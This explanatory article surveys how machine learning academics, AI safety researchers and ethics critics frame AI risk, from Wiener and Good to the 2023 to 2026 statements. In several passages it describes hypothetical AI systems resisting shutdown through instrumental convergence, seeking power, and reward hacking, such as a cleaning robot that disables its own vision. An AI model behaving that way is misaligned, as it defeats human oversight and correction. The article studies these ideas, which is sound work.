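# Why mainstream machine learning academics and AI safety researchers describe AI risk differently

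## Who are the three groups, and what does each mean by risk from AI?

Researchers disagree about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do to people, how likely the worst outcomes are and which dangers deserve attention first. Much of the argument is between three groups. Mainstream machine learning academics are university researchers who publish at general machine learning conferences and specialise in neither safety nor ethics. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. AI safety researchers work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. AI ethics critics study bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and power in AI, and often object to the attention given to human extinction.

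The labels are rough. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the names "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" for convenience, and notes that research on aligning AI with human values sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two.

Both specialist groups are small compared with the field as a whole. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.2% of the papers had ethics or safety as a real aim, with 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

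### Mainstream machine learning academics

The main general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, along with ACL and EMNLP for research on language. Researchers who publish there typically test whether a new method makes a model more accurate or cheaper to train, or whether a model still works on data unlike its training data. Readers can't identify an author's group from the venue alone, because safety and ethics specialists publish there too. In Silva and Oduro's count, 97% of safety papers and about two thirds of ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences.

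When these academics describe a danger, they usually describe a system that fails or a person who misuses it. The best evidence comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, conducted in June and July 2024. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. They described in their own words the single thing that worried them most. Malicious use came first, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and keeping AI under control and in line with human values for 4.0%. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about how people deploy much less clever systems for their own benefit.

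These figures are limited in three ways. The sample covered anyone who had posted a paper in the relevant subject categories, so it includes safety and ethics specialists and people in industry. Respondents named their single greatest worry, so the figures don't show how many also take lesser worries seriously. The answers date from mid-2024, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now.

AI researchers' habit of avoiding speculation about the future also plays a part. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell chaired the chapter on ethics and safety in a report on the future of AI research by AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI. They write that the field learned this habit after it over-promised and suffered for it. The report drew on a panel of 24 experienced researchers and a survey of 475 more, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

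### AI safety researchers

Safety researchers work in safety teams at AI companies, in government institutes and in nonprofit organisations, and some hold university posts. They have no equivalent of NeurIPS. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. To collect 1,780 safety papers, they had to add work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because new results often appear first as preprints and blog posts. Much of the discussion happens on websites such as the Alignment Forum.

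Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, 72% were about interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (adjusting a model's behaviour towards what people want). Only 28 dealt mainly with deception by AI systems, methods of containing them, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro see a mismatch between the field's public case and its research. However, their count leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much of the work on those four topics appears.

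The field's central concern is a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. Conitzer and Russell argue that it is hard to state an objective that covers everything people care about. They call this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. A system that skilfully pursues a badly stated objective will therefore do things its makers never wanted, and if it is more capable than they are, they may be unable to stop it.

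**Alignment** is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. **Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system.

**Instrumental convergence**, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, explains how a wrong goal could lead to a loss of control. A system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither could succeed once switched off. On this argument, a system would not need malice or a survival instinct to resist being shut down. Conitzer and Russell call such intermediate goals logical necessities for almost any objective, but many other researchers doubt that real systems will behave this way.

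**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is, loosely, AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Definitions vary enough to change the answers people give. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI for 111 AI experts as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues gave their respondents no definition, and 51% of them agreed that AGI was inevitable.

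**Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. The second case includes a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

**P(doom)** is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. These numbers are hard to compare because people rarely specify the same event or span of years, so two people who both say 10% may be predicting different things.

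Field's survey also suggests that such numbers reflect broader views of AI. Answers clustered into two outlooks, which Field calls AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Respondents who expected future systems to have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could simply switch those systems off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe.

### AI ethics critics

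The ethics critics' two largest conferences are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both of which began in 2018. They bring together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. Typical questions are whether a face-recognition system makes more errors on some groups than on others, whether someone refused a loan by an algorithm can contest the decision, and who labels the training data and on what terms. FAccT also covers whether institutions should hand certain decisions to computing systems at all.

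Ethics researchers usually describe AI risk as an institution using AI in a way that harms people with little power. Silva and Oduro cite a health algorithm, already in use and under human control, that referred too few Black patients for care. Roytburg and Miller write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical arrangements that reproduce old inequalities on a larger scale. The two groups therefore mean different things by "alignment". Ethics researchers are most concerned with whose intentions a system serves, because a system that does exactly what a harmful employer wants can still harm the employees.

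Suppose a welfare office buys a program that flags claims as fraudulent, and the program wrongly stops payments to thousands of families. The three groups might raise different concerns, and all of them could be right. A mainstream academic might look first at the error rate and at whether the training data resembled the real claims. A safety researcher might suspect that the developers had rewarded the program for cutting payments when they wanted it to catch fraud, and might ask what a far more capable system would do if its developers made the same mistake. An ethics critic would ask why the office could cut off a family's income based only on a program's output, and how the family could appeal.

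Silva and Oduro found a similar contrast in the wording of abstracts. Safety abstracts tend to describe what the model does, with words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions), while ethics abstracts tend to describe who suffers, or how, with words such as "bias" and "groups". About 78% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Part of that gap arises because the coding rules did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people.

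### People who fit more than one group

Many researchers belong to more than one group. Roytburg and Miller classified 4,564 authors with at least two papers on safety or ethics, and 51% of them had used the vocabulary of both fields. The test was loose, since a single paper with keywords from each side made an author "mixed", but it shows that researchers don't divide cleanly into separate groups.

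Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often for different purposes. For example, an ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants to understand a model's internal workings well enough to monitor it.

The ethics conferences now invite some safety work. The call for papers for the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES, 2026) lists control, alignment and the oversight of AI systems alongside labour relations and worker surveillance. FAccT's organisers welcome "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" for their 2027 meeting, meaning work that studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it. They also rule out papers on "purely hypothetical concerns", and an ethics critic and a safety researcher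 could easily disagree about which concerns those are.

Conitzer and Russell consider it misleading to associate ethics with present harms and safety with future ones, as people often do. They argue that AI can be unsafe today, and that building a system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. They add that people from both communities have long campaigned together against autonomous weapons.

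Mainstream academics also disagree among themselves. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The most eminent academics are just as divided. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun together wrote a well-known 2015 review of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio came to share the safety researchers' concerns, and both now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Hinton has also said that the prospect of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, a ranking that Silva and Oduro criticise. Field reported in 2025 that LeCun, by contrast, put the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero.

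Cases like these make the groups harder to compare, because an academic who becomes worried enough to take up safety research full time no longer counts as mainstream. The mainstream could therefore look unconcerned year after year even if a steady number of its members changed their minds and left.

### Five kinds of disagreement

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) break arguments about AI risk into premises and sort these into five kinds. Disagreement over any of these kinds of premise can lead two people to opposite conclusions about AI.

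| Kind of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Current facts | Do today's AI systems ever deceive the people who test them? |
| Forecasts | Will AI outdo the best human scientists before 2030? |
| Causes | If one AI system turned on people, would other AI systems contain the damage? |
| Definitions | Does racial discrimination by a hiring program count as a safety failure? |
| Values | Should a small chance of extinction take priority over certain harm to some people today? |

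Distinguishing these kinds of dispute is useful because they have different remedies. More data can resolve a dispute about current facts, and a well-chosen test can help resolve one about causes. If people only define a word differently, they need to explain what each of them means by it. Experiments can't settle what people ought to value, so disputes about values call for bargaining or a political settlement. Disputes about forecasts are hard to resolve in time, because events may settle them only after the decision the forecasts were meant to guide.

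Koçak and colleagues apply the scheme to interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including one with LeCun and one with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. LeCun predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that the assistant will block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that an existential failure would leave no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how quickly it will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures, which are disagreements about forecasts and causes.

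Other disputes are partly about facts and partly about values. Many ethics critics hold that attention to extinction risk draws money and regulation away from harms already happening, a claim known as the distraction argument. Researchers could in principle check whether this happens by examining budgets and laws. But the argument also rests on a judgement that harms to living, often marginalised people should come first, which a safety researcher could reject even if the evidence showed that the diversion occurs.

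## How did three ways of describing AI risk form before 2023?

People worried about machines escaping human control before AI was an academic field. In the decades after the field formed, the researchers who spoke for it mostly thought a machine takeover was too remote to work on. Organised research on fairness in machine learning began only in the 2010s, and its founders were concerned with discrimination by software already in use.

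### Turing, Wiener and Good

The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines coming to rule people. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, returned to this idea in a 1951 lecture. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the worry a more technical form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He started from a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. People might eventually work out why such a machine acts as it does, but a fast machine could do damage before then. In one example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, learns six months too late that production should have stopped, and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles. In another,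 a machine trained on war games wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival. Wiener wrote that if people can't step in partway, the purpose they give the machine has to be what they truly want, not "a colorful imitation of it". Conitzer and Russell make the same point with their King Midas problem.

The statistician I. J. Good added an argument about speed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, in a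 passage that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Good was hopeful as well as worried, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Computer scientists of the time disagreed about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on this risk called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Expectations for the technology later fell. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect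 of human intelligence, and another 41% said this would take more than 50 years.

### The 2009 AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued publicly against alarm about superintelligence. The participants met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), played down the parallel in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI scientists were open about finding their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

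One subgroup examined fears familiar from science fiction. The panellists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention to nearer problems. Even so, panellists agreed that more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted an intelligence explosion defined more precisely, so that researchers could estimate how likely one was.

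The other two subgroups dealt with shorter-term challenges and with law and ethics. They discussed privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning, criminals or hostile governments putting AI into malware, legal liability for automated decisions, and machines that fake emotion. Much of this resembles the worries O'Donovan and colleagues collected from researchers in 2024. Horvitz and Selman do not mention racial or sex discrimination or job losses.

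Selman later recalled in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings of 2009 came from outside AI and struck the panel as alarmist. Within five years, Selman reported, the mood had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because computers were finally beginning to see and hear. Nobody had predicted this advance, which came from neural networks, an old technique that many researchers had abandoned. More researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, but they didn't agree on what to do about it.

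### The Müller and Bostrom poll, and *Superintelligence*

The Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups between November 2012 and mid-2013. They asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

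| Group | Replies | Average probability of "on balance bad" | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 13% | 8% |
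| All replies | 170 of 549 (31%) | 13% | 18% |

The figures are average probabilities, so the 18% in the bottom row doesn't mean that 18% of experts expected a catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom's headline result, a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, depends heavily on the first two groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Members of these groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most cited authors, on average, gave a 21% chance to bad or extremely bad outcomes and 60% to good outcomes.

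Some people refused to take part because they thought the question foolish. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To test whether sceptics had been less likely to reply, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Those three did not expect high-level machine intelligence to come especially late, but three replies are far too few to rule out non-response bias, a difference in opinion between people who answer a survey and those who don't. Later surveys put similar questions to thousands of researchers.

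Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the safety researchers' argument to a wide public. The book concerns any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom argued that such a system could have almost any goal, however trivial, and that by the logic of instrumental convergence, even a machine that existed only to make paperclips could destroy humanity along the way. Its makers might get only one attempt, so they would need to solve the problem of control beforehand. By December 2014, the book and remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had the media "buzzing with concerns", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

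### The 2015 open letter and overpopulation on Mars

In January 2015 people on both sides of the argument signed the same open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reported over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories. The total later passed 11,000. The signatories included Bostrom and Yudkowsky as well as Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni.

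They could all sign the letter because its requests were modest. It never mentions extinction. The signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

The disagreement was easier to see in the research agenda attached to the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published the agenda as an article, also called *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Their short-term list covers unemployment, inequality, privacy, autonomous weapons, liability for self-driving cars and four technical problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means making sure that meeting those requirements doesn't produce unwanted behaviour. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could meet its requirement perfectly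 by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The other two technical problems are security against attack and human control of a system that is already running.

Russell and colleagues argued that a "non-negligible" chance of someone building human-level AI was enough to justify long-term research on it, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They added that few researchers could be very confident that the chance was negligible, because eminent scientists had been badly wrong before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

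The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars, which might kill people in hundreds of years but which nobody could do anything useful about now. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had already processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people.

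Ng and Russell were partly addressing different questions. The insurance argument concerns how likely human-level AI is, whereas Ng mainly doubted that anyone could prepare for a technology whose workings were unknown. Russell and colleagues had an answer to that doubt, which was that researchers could start working on verification and control immediately. Ng also spoke of software turning "evil" and of machines becoming conscious, but Wiener's and Bostrom's arguments don't depend on either.

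Ng worried more about jobs than about killer AI. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". This is an early version of the distraction argument, and Ng was an industry scientist who was "wildly optimistic" about AI. He had served on one committee on the subject, the 2009 panel. In March 2016 he told a conference that other people were welcome to start committees on it, "but I don't want to be on it", as Fortune (2016) reported.

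### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle what experts believed by surveying them. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who replied chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

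Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about a date but drawn a conclusion about a threat, by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was plainly worried. Bostrom, too, thought the experts in the earlier poll had put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

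They were right about the inference, but their own evidence was weak. They pointed to the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll, more than half of whom gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 people in that group had replied, and an outcome that is "on balance bad" could fall far short of extinction. Neither survey could show what most AI researchers believed about existential risk.

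The two sides were also closer than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent. In a response printed below Dafoe and Russell's article, he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

### How *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* changed the vocabulary

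A few months before that exchange, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley found a way to discuss safety without discussing superintelligence. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine learning system did not intend. They thought talk of extreme scenarios could become "unnecessarily speculative". They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

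| Problem | How the cleaning robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route. |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it disables its own vision. |
| Scalable oversight | It can't keep asking people what they have lost, so it throws out a phone along with the sweet wrappers. |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket. |
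| Distributional shift | It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. |

In the first two cases, the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. In the third, the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often enough. The last two arise from how the robot learns and what it has learned from, even if its objective is correct.

Amodei and colleagues then approached each problem with ordinary methods. For side effects, a designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for changing its surroundings. The simplest penalty is the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. But a robot trained this way would resist every change, including changes that people make. A better penalty would compare the future that results from the robot's actions with the future if it did nothing. This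 penalty can also fail, because a robot carrying a heavy box could do harm if it suddenly did nothing.

Wiener and Bostrom had worried about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen purpose. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put this worry in a form that a graduate student could study by experiment and publish on at a machine learning conference without taking any view on superintelligence. Roytburg and Miller credit the paper with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research programme. The new form lost some of the original argument, and a reader could accept all five of the paper's problems and still see no reason to fear extinction. Amodei and colleagues mention a system that stops people from shutting it down only in passing, in their discussion of side effects, as an interesting problem in its own right.

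*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also set aside privacy, fairness, economics and policy, while expressing strong support for separate work on them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, of the AI Now Institute at New York University, thought this left out the causes of many real accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a workshop paper whose newest references date from 2020, they compared three of the original paper's five problems with real cases.

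One was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its human operator was looking at a phone. US accident investigators put the crash down to an "inadequate safety culture", although it might seem to call for a car that copes better without supervision. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. In another case, a Texas hospital spent $62 million on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson system. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients.

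Raji and Dobbe objected more broadly to the assumption that designers mean well. Netflix released viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations and exposed private records. The company stood to gain from the decision that harmed its subscribers, and Raji and Dobbe doubted that it would have backed down without a lawsuit. They chose their cases to make a point, so the cases can't show how often organisations, rather than algorithms, are to blame. But the cases do show that a taxonomy of design errors leaves out some deaths and losses that investigators have already explained.

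### From fairness workshops to "Stochastic Parrots"

By then the ethics critics had institutions of their own. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning in December 2014, at the conference now called NeurIPS. The workshops led to a separate conference, FAT*, which first met in New York in February 2018 and has been called FAccT since its 2021 meeting.

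At the 2018 meeting, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, presented *Gender Shades*. It audited three commercial products, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin type. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, and an overall accuracy score would have hidden most of that gap.

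The audit gave ethics critics a kind of experiment that other people could repeat, as *Concrete Problems* had done for safety researchers, but it tested named companies' products that were already on sale. Critics soon went beyond error rates. Raji and Dobbe argued that face recognition violates privacy by design, since developers need millions of faces to train and test it. They also counted underpaid data labelling and the energy used in computing among the harms of AI, and these occur even if the finished system works perfectly.

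Gebru and others extended this criticism to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender with Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (under a pseudonym), described such a model as stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. It warned about the financial cost and environmental harm of ever larger models, and about training data that was too large to document and overrepresented the views of dominant groups. It also predicted that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. These concerns did not depend on models becoming more capable, whereas safety researchers worried about the same models mainly because of what more capable successors might do.

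Gebru and Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI at Google. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said the company had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and the paper appeared at FAccT in March. Many ethics researchers concluded that companies could not be trusted to study the harms of their own products, and in December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent organisation.

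### On the eve of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Until then, safety and ethics research had both been small but growing. The twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller studied published 510 papers from the two fields combined in 2020 and 938 in 2022.

By this time, safety researchers were writing technical papers about reward hacking and oversight, much as Amodei and colleagues had, but many still relied on Bostrom's argument about superintelligence to explain why the work mattered. Roytburg and Miller stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its followers often treat reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. Ethics critics objected to that priority, the movement's wealthy donors, and the forecasts.

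Mainstream academics had no comparable programme. Many had signed the 2015 letter, and some already worked on distributional shift and other problems from the safety agenda, simply because models that fail on new data are a practical problem. The most prominent academics disagreed about the rest of the agenda. In 2019, LeCun, Russell and Bengio publicly debated whether machines would ever seek power.

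## What has each group said in public since 2023?

Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the argument about AI risk reached newspapers and governments, largely through short joint statements. The people who signed these statements made different claims and asked for different things.

| Statement | Signatories | Main claim | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 32,000 people, including Bengio and Elon Musk | AI laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control | Stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months |
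| Reply to the pause letter, March 2023 | The four authors of "Stochastic Parrots" | The harms are already here, and people and companies cause them | Regulate for transparency, accountability and fair labour |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Over 350 people at first, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Nothing more specific |
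| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 134,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio and many public figures | Nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Prohibit its development until then |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 employees of AI companies at first | The world has no tools for slowing the most advanced AI deliberately | US support for an international effort to build them |

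### The March 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 open letter, also wrote the first of these statements, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would agree on safety rules for advanced AI. The Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

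The letter drew on the concerns of all three groups. It opened with questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. Its references included both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The Institute also wanted watermarks on AI-generated media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

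Before the Institute began to verify names, the list of signatures included fake entries for LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

Genuine signatures are hard to interpret too. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 responses and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director of an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

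Most of them signed to draw attention to the issue. Some hoped to hurry regulators, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, concentrated power and damage to the environment, all of which ethics critics also raise. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, sounded more like a safety researcher. He said developers normally release software, see what goes wrong and fix it, but with AI there might be a future "where you only have one shot".

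The 37 respondents chose to answer, so they can't represent the tens of thousands who signed the pause letter. But their answers show that signing it is poor evidence that someone expected extinction, or even wanted the pause.

### The reply from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell published a reply to the letter on 31 March 2023. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Gebru also complained that the Institute had cited their paper to support nearly the opposite of the paper's argument. In a post that ForkLog quoted, she wrote that one of the biggest harms of large language models comes from claiming that they have "human-competitive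 intelligence", a phrase from the letter's first sentence.

Later progress has weakened the factual part of that complaint. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that by the end of 2025, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The rest of the reply doesn't depend on how capable AI is. The Future of Life Institute had written of "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could control. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, pausing training would not address these harms, because companies could keep using the systems they already had. The four authors wanted regulators to require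 transparency, hold companies accountable and prevent exploitative labour.

Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The four authors also objected to the Institute itself. They called it a longtermist organisation, one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and linked it to a vision of enhanced "posthumans" colonising space. *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) reproduces a passage in which they say they were "dismayed" by the number of computing professionals who had signed. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that many of those professionals had signed for other reasons.

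Other academics shared the four authors' priorities. After Hinton began warning about AI that spring, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on present problems.

### One sentence on extinction

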